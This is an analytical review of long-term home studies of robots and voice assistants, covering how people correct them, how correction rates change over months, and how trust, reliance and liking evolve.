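Thanks are ambiguous at home too. Mahmood and colleagues logged 174 exchanges of greetings and gratitude with Alexa. Most were presumably just good manners, but people also said "Thank you" to make a reminder stop. A robot that treated thanks as a reward for whatever it was doing at the time would learn to continue the reminder instead of stopping it.

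### Pointing, pushing and showing

Clicking on Sophie's bowl pointed out the object but not what to do with it, and some participants told the researchers they didn't know how the robot interpreted a click. People with smart speakers have to refer to objects in words. Mathur and colleagues report that when the medication assistant could not remember an earlier conversation, people referred it to household things such as their pillbox, which it could not check. A household robot with a camera could look at the pillbox, but it would still need to determine why the person had mentioned it. One caregiver explained that a question about the pillbox was sometimes about the morning's pills and sometimes about what was left for the evening.

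The home studies contain very little about touch. In principle, pushing a robot's arm is more informative than stopping the robot, because a push has a direction and a force. If a robot is holding a cup near a laptop and someone pushes its arm away, the push shows where the cup should not be at that moment, but it could also mean that the arm was too high or that the person wanted to reach past it.

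At the other extreme, app settings such as a no-go zone, or the choice of a pile for socks in Memo's app, leave no doubt about what the robot should do. But owners can correct only what the manufacturer included in the menu.

Demonstrations contain the most detail, but most of it is irrelevant. For *Train your robot in AR* (2024), Belardinelli, Wang and colleagues left a pair of augmented-reality glasses, which overlay virtual objects on the real room, in an office lobby at the Honda Research Institute in Germany for about 13 weeks. Staff and PhD students could put them on whenever they liked and teach a virtual robot in a virtual kitchen, without a script or a supervisor. After someone heated milk in the microwave, for example, the robot would state what it had learned and, with the person's permission, ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the microwave could also heat cola. From several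 examples it could infer a broader category, such as bread from white bread and bagels.

These questions cover some of what a demonstration leaves out. Heating milk, for example, doesn't show the robot what else belongs in a microwave. The robot asked about foods and appliances but not about times or people, so it could learn that the microwave heats milk without learning that nobody should use it after the baby is asleep. The researchers had analysed only the questionnaires when they reported the study, so it is unclear how well people answered the robot's questions. Only two of the 33 people in the analysis came back for a third session.

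A robot that learns how one person teaches may also be poorly prepared for the next person. In *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2024), 60 people taught a robot with an arm and a wheeled base to recognize household objects. This too was a controlled study, but a long one, with five sessions per person. In each session, the participant put five objects in front of the robot, labelled them on a tablet and then tested whether it could find and point to the right one. Each of three groups taught a robot with a different learning model, because such models differ in how quickly they forget old objects while learning new ones.

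Ayub and colleagues found that teaching styles varied widely between people and that the robot's performance affected how people taught. They conclude that it is inadequate to test robots' learning models in the usual way, on tidy image sets collected by researchers. Their participants were only naming objects on a table, without the distractions of a home, so corrections at home probably vary at least as much. One person may say "careful" as a serious warning, while another says it every time the robot passes the vase.

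### Age, memory and dialect

Young children often keep trying when a device doesn't respond to their voice. Cheng, Yen and colleagues (2018), in *Why Doesn't It Work?*, put a tablet game into the homes of 14 preschoolers for two weeks. Part of the game relied on the child's voice and did not work. In more than three-quarters of the 107 recordings, according to Disabled World, the children kept trying without any sign of frustration, in one case with a long drawn-out "quack". They asked an adult for help in only six. According to the University of Washington, the adults usually told the child to try again and tried it themselves, but soon decided that something was wrong. The child agreed to stop only when the adults declared the game broken. A young child's persistence is therefore poor evidence that a robot's response was nearly right.

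The difference may be smaller among older children. Mavrina and colleagues compared children aged 6 to 11 with parents and found no significant effect of age on how people repaired misunderstandings. But the study included so few families that it could have missed a small or moderate difference.

When a person has memory problems, the correction itself may be mistaken. When the medication assistant prompted him, one man with mild cognitive impairment asked why he should take his pill now, since he thought he had already taken it. An objection that gives a reason is normally among the most useful forms of correction, but his reason may have been false. He could miss a dose if a robot simply obeyed him, or take it twice if the robot insisted. Mathur and colleagues report that caregivers were especially inclined to ask the assistant for explanations, because they often relied on it to check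 whether their partner had taken the medicine. None of the participants had a diagnosis of dementia, so the study can't show how people correct a machine once their memory or language is more severely affected.

There is less evidence on dialect and second languages. Mavrina and colleagues asked families how often dialect or unusual phrasing had caused an error, but combined the answers with those to five other questions. All the participants in the study by Mahmood and colleagues were fluent in English, yet some mistakenly called the speaker "Alexis", 49 times in total, and each time it treated the request as not addressed to it. If a robot fails to recognise "stop" in some accents, people with those accents will have to correct it more often and in cruder ways, and the robot may learn less from them.

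### Fuller or only longer?

A robot that runs on a language model can, in principle, accept a reason, a rule and an exception in one ordinary sentence. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, people corrected a simulated robot by typing to it. But no study seems to have measured whether people who can correct a robot this freely at home say more about what they mean or just use more words.

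Halfway through their four-week study, Mahmood and colleagues added a version of Alexa that passed people's questions to ChatGPT. Participants in only four of the 15 homes used it, and it ran on a model that is now several generations old. About 69 per cent of the exchanges succeeded, compared with 57 per cent of ordinary questions to Alexa. The woman who had struggled with her medicine reminder asked it for help with falling asleep, then asked why the room should be dark, and got a sensible answer. When she had heard enough, she thanked it, said there was nothing else and then said "No, nothing", which it took for another question. Although the system coped well with her ordinary speech until then, it needed a fixed command, "Alexa, stop", to end the conversation.

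The older recordings suggest that many people start by describing in full what they want and then learn to leave things out. One German boy asked Alexa what he could do with his mum and sister, and it didn't respond. His mother tried three versions and succeeded with "events in" and the name of their city, which left out both the people and the purpose. One of the caregivers in the medication study described this kind of adjustment as learning to speak Google. Open language could therefore make corrections fuller by letting people say what they would have said anyway.

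The gain will probably be greater for reasons than for scope. People readily explain that they have taken their medicine or that they meant a different person, but they rarely say how long an instruction should last, and the caregiver's "every day" is an exception. Extra words don't necessarily help. The man who sarcastically praised Alexa's work spent about a dozen turns rephrasing and adding details to a question about Joe Biden's parents. All of them were about what he wanted to know, which a person would have understood from the second attempt.

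People may also carry habits from older machines over to new ones. One caregiver in the medication study thought the assistant could be made to work, saying "we just need to know the right words and timings". Someone who has spent years looking for the right words may keep giving a new robot clipped commands, even if it could understand a full explanation.

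## How often people correct, and how that changes

People may correct a robot less as the months pass, but this doesn't show that the robot has become easier to live with, because they may have switched it off. Most of the long-term figures come from smart speakers and Cobot, a software character that people trained for five months in an online community.

### Corrections per opportunity

The *correction rate* is the number of corrections divided by the number of opportunities to make one. Suppose a robot vacuum runs 12 times in its first week and its owner stops it during six of those runs. By the third month, she runs it twice a week and stops it once. Her weekly corrections have fallen from six to one, but her correction rate is still one for every two runs.

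Use often falls, as it did with the Swiss Roombas. In *A robot intervention for adults with ADHD and insomnia*, six people had a sleep robot for 21 nights. Two used it every night, but another used it only five times, all in the first week. Even if that person had complained every time they used it, their weekly count of complaints would have dropped to zero in week two. Faults can also reduce use. *Co-STAR* (2026) describes a robot that led mental exercises for people with dementia. It completed 31 sessions in nine homes in one week, but technical problems often prevented more, which also meant fewer opportunities to correct the robot.

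An opportunity can be a run, an hour, an action or a fault, and the correction rate depends on which one is used. One person used the sleep robot for two hours a night and another for an average of 27 minutes, so the same number of complaints per night would give very different hourly rates. Corrections per hour show how much of a burden the robot is. Corrections per fault show how many of its mistakes get any feedback, which is more useful to an engineer who wants the robot to learn.

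Repeated attempts make corrections harder to count. Mahmood and colleagues found 632 errors in 2,552 exchanges with Alexa in older adults' homes, but many of these were failed attempts to fix an earlier error. Merging each chain of attempts into a single problem left 346 problems. People resolved 160 of them, which is 25 per cent of the errors but 46 per cent of the problems.

If we ignore corrections that the robot didn't deserve, a weekly count is the product of three numbers:

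corrections per week = uses per week × faults per use × corrections per fault

If a robot runs ten times a week, goes wrong in half of those runs, and people correct four faults in five, it receives 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 corrections a week. Halving any one of the three numbers reduces this to two, so the weekly count alone doesn't show which one changed.

### Five months of training Cobot

LambdaMOO is a virtual world, modelled on a mansion, where people talk and act by typing. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes how LambdaMOO users trained Cobot, a character that lived alongside them. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. It had been in LambdaMOO since September 1999, answering questions about who talked to whom. On 10 May 2000 the researchers also let it act unprompted, and they logged what happened until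 10 October.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. Four started a conversation about sport or politics, two started a word game called a roll call, and the other three were commenting on the mood of the room, introducing two people and staying silent. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish", and the software also counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker feedback. It applied all feedback to Cobot's latest unprompted action, so if someone hugged Cobot for answering a question, the software might count the hug as a reward for an earlier remark about politics.

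Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, about one every three and a half minutes, and 254 people rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, or about 5 in every 100. With five to twenty people in the room, the average person responded to between one action in 100 and one in 400. The correction rates must have been lower, because these responses include praise.

The events probably leave out one blunt kind of correction, silencing Cobot. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) mentions a command that stopped Cobot from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time. Users expected to be able to silence non-human objects. The paper doesn't list this command among the signals Cobot learned from.

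Most of the feedback came from a few people. Of the 254 people, 218 gave 20 feedback events or fewer, less than one a week. Fifteen gave 50 or more, and together they must have supplied at least two-fifths of the total. User M alone gave 594, about 19 per cent of the total. User S, another of the most dedicated trainers, gave only 69.

Twenty events spread over nine actions is about two per action, far too few to establish what someone likes. For most people, Cobot ended up choosing almost evenly among its actions. But User M clearly liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them with 99 per cent probability for that user. It learned a separate set of preferences for each person and combined those of whoever was present, partly so that the most active trainers would not decide everything.

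People's feedback also depended on who else was present and what had already happened. User O particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its own room to train it alone, and seemed to want different things from it there. The researchers speculate that User B was more likely to ignore Cobot when many friends were around. Feedback to a home robot could easily vary in the same way, since someone who corrects a fault when alone may let it pass during dinner with guests.

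Over the five months, feedback per action fell, even for Users M and S, whose preferences Cobot had learned. The published curve is a running average from the first day, so it understates how far feedback had dropped by October. Isbell and colleagues suggest that satisfied people felt no need to keep rewarding Cobot or to punish an occasional mistake. They also suggest that people's tastes changed, and that something fun when it was new could become an irritant.

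Satisfaction is a good explanation for User M but a weaker one for User S. Cobot learned that User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, but gave them a probability of only 38 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if it had chosen evenly. Most of its actions for User S were still of other kinds, so there should have been plenty left to correct. User S may not have minded those actions, or may have got bored. A simpler possibility is that User S visited the Living Room less. The curve appears to divide each person's feedback by all of Cobot's actions, including those taken while that person was away, so fewer visits would also make it fall.

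### Four reasons for a decline

Four causes could bring the count of corrections down, and each would leave a different pattern in a good enough log:

| Cause | Uses per week | Faults per use | Corrections per fault | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot improved | Steady or rising | Fall | Steady | The drop follows an update or a successful correction |
| The person got used to the fault | Steady | Steady | Fall slowly | The person still corrects other faults |
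| The person gave up | Steady, then often falling | Steady | Fall after failed corrections | Workarounds appear |
| The person used the robot less | Fall | Steady | Steady | Gaps between runs get longer |

As long as a person keeps using the robot, the first three columns look the same whether she has got used to a fault or given up on correcting it. What happened just before her corrections declined can help tell the two apart. If she told the robot to leave the study nine times, it stayed each time, and she never tried again, she has probably given up. Researchers could also make the robot respond visibly to every objection for a fortnight. Someone who had given up might then start correcting it again, while someone who no longer minded the fault would have no reason to. From the start, Cobot's designers wanted it to learn quickly because they expected people to lose interest in training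 it if they couldn't see any effect.

People can also learn to avoid causing a fault, which makes the robot appear to have improved in the log. In *Interacting with Alexa*, Senette (2026) followed an Italian woman with Down syndrome who used Alexa at home for nine months, usually interacting with it 600 to 850 times a month. Her retries (commands she repeated after a failure) fell from about 20 per cent in the early months to under 10 per cent at the end. Her use held steady, and her requests succeeded more often.

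Senette attributes this to the woman adapting to the device. For example, she had trouble saying "Alexa" and at first said "Alessa", then seemed to realise that her pronunciation didn't have to be perfect. "Stop" wasn't a word she used every day, but she could often get the same result with "basta" or "salta". This explanation is probably right, though Amazon may also have improved Alexa's software during those nine months. A newcomer with similar speech could test this by using the same device at the end of the study. If the newcomer failed as often as the woman had at the start, the change would be due to her adapting rather than to better software.

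Her log also shows why monthly counts can mislead. A graph of her retries would drop to zero in August because the device was off all month, but she used it more in September than in any other month.

The results for the German families in the five-week study by Mavrina and colleagues are harder to interpret. Between the first and second phases of the study, the average number of times that adults reworded a failed request fell from 16.4 to 4.7, and for children it fell from 20.2 to 9.6. But breakdowns that people didn't try to repair also fell, from 18.8 to 8.5 for adults and from 13.3 to 5.4 for children. These are raw counts, and the researchers don't give the number of requests in each phase. We'd expect all of the counts to fall if the families simply talked to Alexa less. *Investigating the Day-to-Day Experiences of Users with Traumatic Brain Injury* cites an earlier study by Beneteau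 and others in which families did talk to Alexa less.

Comparing the counts with each other partly avoids this problem. In both phases, children made about 2.7 repair attempts for every breakdown they left alone, so falling use could explain the whole decline in their repairs. For adults, the ratio fell from about 1.2 to 0.8, which hints that some were giving up. The evidence is weak, because there were only nine families and Mavrina and colleagues found a statistically significant decline in only one repair strategy, repetition.

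In the older adults' homes, the share of exchanges with an error stayed between 20 and 30 per cent in each of the four weeks, and Mahmood and colleagues found no distinct change in how people tried to fix the errors. Errors were slightly more common in week one, when participants were trying out Alexa, and in week three, when they were trying out its new ChatGPT feature. Four weeks may be too short for people to give up or adapt, especially as habits with the Atlanta Roombas took about two months to settle.

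### People are stricter with a competent robot

The three numbers in the weekly count also affect one another. A laboratory experiment suggests that people correct a different share of a good robot's mistakes than of a bad one's, so if a robot makes half as many mistakes, people won't necessarily correct it half as often.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it tried to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. The robot was on course to succeed in 75 per cent of attempts for half of the participants and 25 per cent for the other half. When it was going to fail, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour or a spot with no hole.

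The researchers also varied how the arm moved. *Predictable* motion took a short, efficient path. *Legible* motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could guess the target early, and *illegible* motion started towards the wrong targets. Ten people saw each combination of competence and motion. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone received the maximum payment.

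The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot more, and therefore to correct it later and miss more of its mistakes. They found the opposite:

| | Robot on course to succeed in 25% of attempts | Robot on course to succeed in 75% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
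| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |

People stepped in about a second earlier with the competent robot, but only when its motion was legible or predictable. Legibility did not significantly affect how accurately they judged whether a correction was needed. This is a little surprising, since legible motion is meant to reveal the target early.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and intervene at the first sign of trouble, while they give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The experiment didn't test this directly, but it looks more likely than fatigue, which is an obvious alternative because the worse robot needed a correction in three attempts out of four. People who were getting tired should have missed more failures as they went on, but participants missed more in the first half of the experiment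 than in the second.

People corrected the worse robot more often per attempt but less often per failure. In 1,920 attempts by each robot, they corrected the worse one 1,411 times and the better one 539 times, a ratio of about 2.6. The published counts don't quite match the percentages in the table, so the exact figures may be slightly off, but the difference between the robots is too large for this to matter.

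The researchers also measured how hard people pushed and how precisely they placed the shape. They report that more effort went with more precision, as many learning methods assume, but the correlation was very weak, between 0.01 and 0.18 depending on the condition. A robot could therefore learn almost nothing about how precise a correction was from how hard the person pushed.

All of this happened in a single session, and no participant saw the robot get better. If the same effect holds at home, people will correct a larger share of a robot's remaining faults as it improves over several months, and they will also correct some things it does properly. The fall in corrections would then understate its improvement. A person might even feel that the robot was getting worse when only her standards had risen.

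Corrections can also become more frequent because people change how they supervise. Users of Claude Code, a software-writing agent from the AI company Anthropic, can approve each action or let the agent continue without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, which summarises the same Anthropic study, this rises to more than 40 per cent among people with at least 750 sessions, and the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 to about 9 per cent.

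People may interrupt an agent more as they give it more freedom because they lose another way to object. Someone who approves every step can object by refusing one, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she stops approving each step, she has to interrupt to make the same objection. Experienced users may therefore object no more often than beginners, even though they interrupt more. They are also the people who chose to keep using the agent, since those who gave up early never reached 750 sessions. Owners could likewise intervene more often with a household robot that stops asking permission as they gain confidence.

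### Rates in homes

Studies of robots in homes usually count how often people use the robot, not how often they correct it. In *Exploring the Presence of Humanoid Social Robots at Home*, four older adults lived with a small humanoid called Ka Ka for two weeks. The researchers recorded 506 interactions, between 2 and 26 per person per day, but report only which features people used. Smart speaker logs cover much longer periods. Mozilla published an analysis of 259,164 commands from 170 owners of Alexa and Google Home devices, and the 82 Alexa owners' logs covered 210 days on average.

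Dividing the totals in these studies by their length gives rough daily rates:

| People and device | Length | Use | Errors and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 homes of older adults, Alexa | 4 weeks | 6 exchanges per home per day | 1.5 errors a day, of which people tried to fix about 1 |
| 9 German families, Alexa | 5 weeks | 15 requests per family per day | 2 breakdowns a day, with a successful repair every three or four days |
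| 1 woman with Down syndrome, Alexa | 9 months | 20 to 28 interactions a day | Retries fell from about 20% to under 10% |
| 82 owners, Alexa | 210 days on average | 18 commands per day of use | No count |
| 4 older adults, Ka Ka | 2 weeks | 9 interactions per person per day | No count |

On average, a household with a smart speaker encounters one or two errors a day and tries to fix some of them. Households differ widely, though. The German families each made between 166 and 1,087 requests in five weeks. Mozilla's average covers only the days when people used Alexa, so it is higher than an average over all days would be. Someone who gave 18 commands every day in January but 18 on only one day in June would have the same average in both months.

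For robots in homes, the nearest thing to a correction rate is still the share of short runs in the Swiss Roomba diaries. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* recommends logging errors such as missed dockings, how often a robot mistakes other sounds for a command, and how often it raises an alert. These records would give the number of faults per use. To get the number of corrections per fault, researchers would also have to record what the person did next, though the lack of a response can mean several things.

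The smart-speaker logs do contain one frequently repeated correction. On both Alexa and Google Home, Mozilla found nearly twice as many requests to turn the volume down as up, which suggests that the default was too loud for most homes. If a speaker learned from these requests to start more quietly, they should become rarer. But a lower default for everyone would not have suited the woman in Senette's study, who liked her music loud and kept turning it up, sometimes so high that Alexa couldn't hear her tell it to stop.

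## How trust changes over months

People who trust a robot are more likely to leave it to work alone, and so to miss its faults. Trust should therefore affect how often people correct a robot, but researchers use the word "trust" for several things that don't always occur together.

Here, *trust* is what a person says she expects the robot to do, *reliance* is what she lets it do unwatched, and *liking* is how much she enjoys having it. The Swiss participants who went out to escape their Roomba's noise relied on it partly because they didn't like being near it. The 71-year-old woman grew fond of her Roomba but stopped using it.

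Researchers can easily measure one aspect of trust and report another. Gul, Turner and Fuentes reviewed research on older adults' trust in assistive robots and found that most studies took place in laboratories and used questionnaires, which record what people say rather than what they let a robot do. The questionnaires may not measure trust well either. In *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, older adults filled in three standard trust questionnaires before and after a robot called Stretch did two household tasks. Questions about human qualities, such as whether the robot was sincere or moral, didn't fit what the participants thought made a robot trustworthy.

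### Expecting nine and getting six

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliably the robot does a given task. Suppose a woman expects her robot to clean the kitchen without trouble nine times in ten, but it succeeds only six times. She trusts it too much, and this affects whether she watches it. If the robot fails while she is out, she spends ten minutes clearing up. Staying nearby would prevent this, but takes two minutes of her time on every run. She expects to spend an average of one minute per run clearing up if she goes out, so she goes out. She actually spends an average of four, and would do better to stay.

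If she keeps count, she will find out fairly soon, because a robot that succeeded nine times in ten would fail four or more times in ten runs only about 1 per cent of the time. Her trust should then fall from nine expected successes in ten to six. A questionnaire would record this as a loss of trust, even though her expectations had become accurate. If she were so annoyed that she expected only three successes in ten, she would be underestimating the robot by as much as she had overestimated it before. A falling trust score is therefore hard to interpret without the robot's success rate.

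A person may need different expectations of the same robot in different places. If it handles the hall nine times in ten but the fringed rug only three times in ten, a single answer to "Do you trust it?" will be wrong about at least one of them.

### The dip and rise in 70 homes

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) is the largest of these home studies. The researchers placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and collected people's opinions at six points through questionnaires and interviews. The robot was Karotz, a rabbit 30 centimetres high that read out the news and weather, played the radio and gave reminders. People's evaluations dropped at first and rose later. The researchers attributed the rise to the *mere-exposure effect*, the tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar. The factors they found most important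 once people had the robot were its usefulness, social presence and attractiveness, and how enjoyable it was, so their results are closer to liking than to trust.

The early drop in trust looks at least partly like calibration. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2018) reports interviews with 21 participants. Before the robot arrived, they mostly talked about what it might be like. One man hoped it would tell him information he normally looked up on his computer, so that he could stay sitting down. On the day the robot was introduced, a 55-year-old woman said she hadn't yet managed to hear the weather forecast. At that stage, people's attempts to use the robot failed mostly because they were inexperienced, but two weeks later they usually failed because the robot didn't work very well.

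The later rise is harder to interpret because many people had dropped out by then. The researchers interviewed 21 people before the robot came and again on the day it arrived, 18 after two weeks, 17 after a month, 13 after two months and 7 after six months. Some of the 14 who dropped out had stopped using the robot, but not necessarily all of them, and the proportion among all 70 households may have been different.

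Departures like these can raise an average without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 14 people rate the robot 3 out of 7 and seven rate it 6, for an average of 4. If the 14 leave, the average rises to 6. De Graaf and colleagues noted a similar effect in their interviews, where the people left at two months were more positive about the robot's benefits now that the rejecters had gone. They also let people who took part in both the interviews and the questionnaires keep their robot after completing the study, which gave those who wanted one an extra reason to stay.

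Dropout probably explains part of the rise in ratings. The mere-exposure effect may explain the rest, since people could well come to like a talking rabbit robot after living with it for six months. Comparing the early and late ratings of only the people who stayed to the end would separate the two. If their early ratings were already high, familiarity had little to do with the rise.

People also stop using robots for different reasons at different times. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017) concludes from the same 70 robots that enjoyment and ease of use win people over at first, while usefulness keeps them using the robot. This fits the Roomba ratings, which fell over six months for usefulness but not for ease of use. It fits the last Karotz interviews less well. Most of the people who still saw benefits in the robot valued its company more than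 anything it did for them, which surprised the researchers.

### Robots kept after their use has faded

People can want to keep a robot they like even when they no longer rely on it for much. At six months, most of the remaining Karotz owners said they would like to keep the robot and would miss it if somebody took it away. A 27-year-old woman said she would regret no longer having it, and that "in that sense it has a benefit". Another woman, aged 22, had tried most of its programs and found it boring, like a toy. The occasional Roomba users in Switzerland also wanted to keep theirs.

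Wanting to keep a robot is poor evidence of trusting it. Leaving a robot on a shelf takes no effort, and while it sits there it makes no mistakes that would test anyone's opinion of it.

People can also end up using a robot only for the few things it does dependably. *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) is the longest record of this. Five women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone had RoBoHoN, a small talking robot made by Sharp, in their homes for 18 months. All had mild cognitive impairment or a psychosis that began late in life. Each had already tried the robot for two to five months and then spent two months without it, so some of the novelty had probably worn off before the 18 months began.

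The women rated the robot's usability on a standard scale from 0 to 100, where 70 or more is generally acceptable:

| | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 18 months | Wanted to keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 90 | 87.5 | Yes |
| Woman 2 | 77.5 | 80 | 95 | 80 | Yes |
| Woman 3 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 65 | 80 | Yes |
| Woman 4 | 72.5 | 85 | 80 | 85 | Yes |
| Woman 5 | 82.5 | 90 | 62.5 | 72.5 | No |

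The average score rose slightly, from 75.5 to 81, and nobody dropped out. But when the researchers interviewed the women and their caregivers at four months, the most common complaint was about conversation, because the robot answered slowly, went off topic or repeated itself. Nagata and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the women used the robot. They exchanged greetings, asked for the date or the weather and made small talk. The scale mostly measured whether they could operate the robot and had got into the habit of doing so.

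The women's reliance on the robot seems fairly well matched to what it could do. One woman used it to get her bearings in the morning and to check the weather and news, which it could manage. She could do this without expecting it to follow a long story. But nobody measured trust directly, and the robot's interaction logs stopped after about eight months, when the researchers replaced their customised version with the ordinary commercial one. The evidence for the last ten months of daily use comes from reports by the women and the people around them.

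The fifth woman talked to the robot every day and considered its news and weather reliable, but she gave it up at the end because its conversation was repetitive. Hers was also the only rating that finished lower than it started. With five people this could be a coincidence, but her case shows that someone can trust a robot's information, use it daily and still not want to keep it.

People also showed their liking for the robot in practical ways. One woman made it a cushion. Another kept something cold beside it after it commented on the heat. When her robot was replaced, she was confused that the count of days since it was first switched on had restarted. The replacement looked identical, but with the wrong number of days it apparently wasn't quite the same robot to her. A manufacturer that replaces a broken household robot could lose some of the owner's attachment in the same way, and perhaps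 some of her trust.

### When a fault lowers trust

Anyone who lives with a robot for months will see it fail. Three studies tested or asked about the effect on trust, and they seem to disagree:

| | Stroke exercises | Supplement reminder | Self-reflection robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Clinic, 5 to 7 weeks | Laboratory, one session | Home, 48 hours |
| Fault | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong pill named once | Awkward pauses, some restarts |
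| Who put it right | A clinician | The robot, at once | The user |
| How researchers assessed trust | One questionnaire, at the end | People who saw the error compared with people who didn't | Questionnaires before and after |
| Result | High trust, and people said faults mattered little | Lower trust after the error | Lower trust in robots' advice |

The first study, *A robot goes to rehab* (Feingold-Polak, Barzel and Levy-Tzedek, 2021), followed stroke patients in Israel over 15 sessions. They practised everyday arm movements, such as arranging coloured cups to match a picture, with instructions and feedback from either the humanoid robot Pepper or an ordinary computer. The study is long by the field's standards. *Long-term interactions with social robots*, by Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, counts anything with more than three sessions over three days as long-term.

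The sensors sometimes misread the tag on a cup or a key, so the system told patients they were wrong when they were right. This is irritating for someone relearning to use a hand. A clinician stood in the corner of the room and replaced tags that kept failing. If the system made more than two mistakes in a row, the game was restarted, which usually helped.

After the last session, the ten patients who had trained with the robot rated its trustworthiness 4.3 out of 5 on average, and the eight who had used the computer rated the computer 3.9. Both groups gave an average of 2 when asked how much the mistakes had influenced their trust, where 1 meant not at all. One patient said that "humans also make mistakes". Feingold-Polak and colleagues conclude that faults did not affect long-term trust.

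That conclusion is too strong. The patients answered questions about trust only once, so nobody knows whether it fell and recovered, and no group had a system that worked perfectly. The questionnaire also missed two women who had chosen to leave the computer group. The patients reported that the faults hadn't bothered them much, but that doesn't mean their trust stayed the same.

In *Friendly but Faulty*, Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022) invited 17 people, mostly over 60, to a laboratory furnished as a living room. A small humanoid robot, NAO, reminded each of them to take a daytime supplement, though the researchers had told everyone not to swallow anything. With ten of them, the robot pointed to the night-time pill, asked whether that was clear, then apologised and named the right one. The other seven were the comparison group.

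People who saw the error gave the robot an average trust score of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the others. With some participants, NAO behaved warmly, offering a handshake and, after a mistake, putting its hand on its chest and bowing. Among those who saw the error, average trust was nearly the same for the warm robot (3.12) and the cold one (3.11). Without an error, the warm robot scored higher, 4.11 against 3.33, but these averages come from three people and four people.

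Masala and Giorgi (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, say the error significantly reduced trust, but their experiment can't really support this. The two groups, of ten and seven people, differed by about half a point. Scores within each group typically varied by nearly a point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the third study, trust fell without any dramatic failure. González, Geiskkovitch and Young (*Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, 2023) left a NAO robot for 48 hours with each of 14 older adults who lived alone in Winnipeg. The robot asked general questions, such as what had been on their mind lately, waited until they stopped talking and asked a follow-up. It did not process their words, and the researchers told the participants this. Participants had a median of seven conversations, and nine of the 14 said reflecting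 aloud had helped them in some way.

Even so, participants' trust in advice from robots fell by an average of one point on a six-point scale. The robot never gave advice, so the drop reflected a change in what they expected of robots in general. One participant said afterwards, "I wouldn't take advice from a robot". Participants also became less anxious about robots, but less comfortable with them and less inclined to use one for a long time.

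Three differences might explain the pattern. Masala and Giorgi favor *what was at stake*. They contrast the supplement error with another experiment, in which older adults' trust held steady while a robot gave them low-risk health advice. But their account mentions no deliberate mistake by that robot, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the error. The Winnipeg study doesn't fit their explanation either, since trust fell there even though a badly timed question could hardly hurt anyone.

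*Visible repair* fits the stroke study better. Feingold-Polak and colleagues suggest that patients were forgiving because the team fixed faults on the spot and the patients knew the system was a prototype. If so, the patients were partly trusting the clinician in the room, who would not be there at home. An apology from the robot may not be an adequate substitute. In the supplement experiment, the robot corrected itself immediately and still scored lower.

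In Winnipeg, low expectations seem to have protected people from disappointment, as several participants said, but their trust in robots' advice still fell, even though people who expect little should have little trust to lose. The order of events may explain this. According to González and colleagues' description of the procedure, people filled in the first questionnaire before the researcher stressed that the robot was not intelligent. Their trust may have fallen within minutes because of that explanation, rather than over two days of living with the robot.

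A simpler difference is how much else people had seen the robot do. In the supplement experiment, the only instruction that mattered was wrong the first time. A stroke patient probably received around a hundred verdicts or more over 15 sessions, most of them correct, so a few wrong ones barely changed the robot's overall record. This difference, together with the different ways of measuring trust, seems the most likely explanation of the three results, but no one has tested it. If it is right, a fault in the first week at home would do more damage to trust than the same fault in the fifth month. Researchers could test this by giving every household the same robot with the same deliberate fault, in week one for half of them and in month five for the rest.

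### Whether people who trust a robot correct it less

None of these studies measured both trust and corrections over months. The indirect evidence doesn't much support the idea that people who trust a robot more correct it less, because they watch it less and see less need. People were stricter with the more competent robot in the experiment with coloured shapes, and experienced users of Claude Code both rely on it more and interrupt it more.

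Treating trust as one belief causes part of the confusion. A person can expect a robot to do the task well, which gives her less reason to correct it, and separately expect it to change when she corrects it, which gives her more. The caregiver who was still looking for the right words for the medication assistant had little confidence that it would do the task well but plenty that it would respond to correction. The people who gave up clicking on objects while training the baking robot had stopped expecting it to change when they corrected it, and so lost one way of correcting it.

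The Karotz interviews contain a similar hint. At two weeks, trial and error made up 9 per cent of the experiences people described, and adjusting the robot or their own behaviour to make it work made up 8 per cent. By six months both had fallen to zero. Personalising the robot, such as by changing its settings, rose from 3 per cent at two weeks to 11 per cent at one and two months, and was still 8 per cent at six. The people who stayed had apparently stopped struggling with the robot but still thought it worth changing. These percentages reflect what a shrinking and increasingly satisfied group chose to talk about, so they can't show that trust caused these changes.

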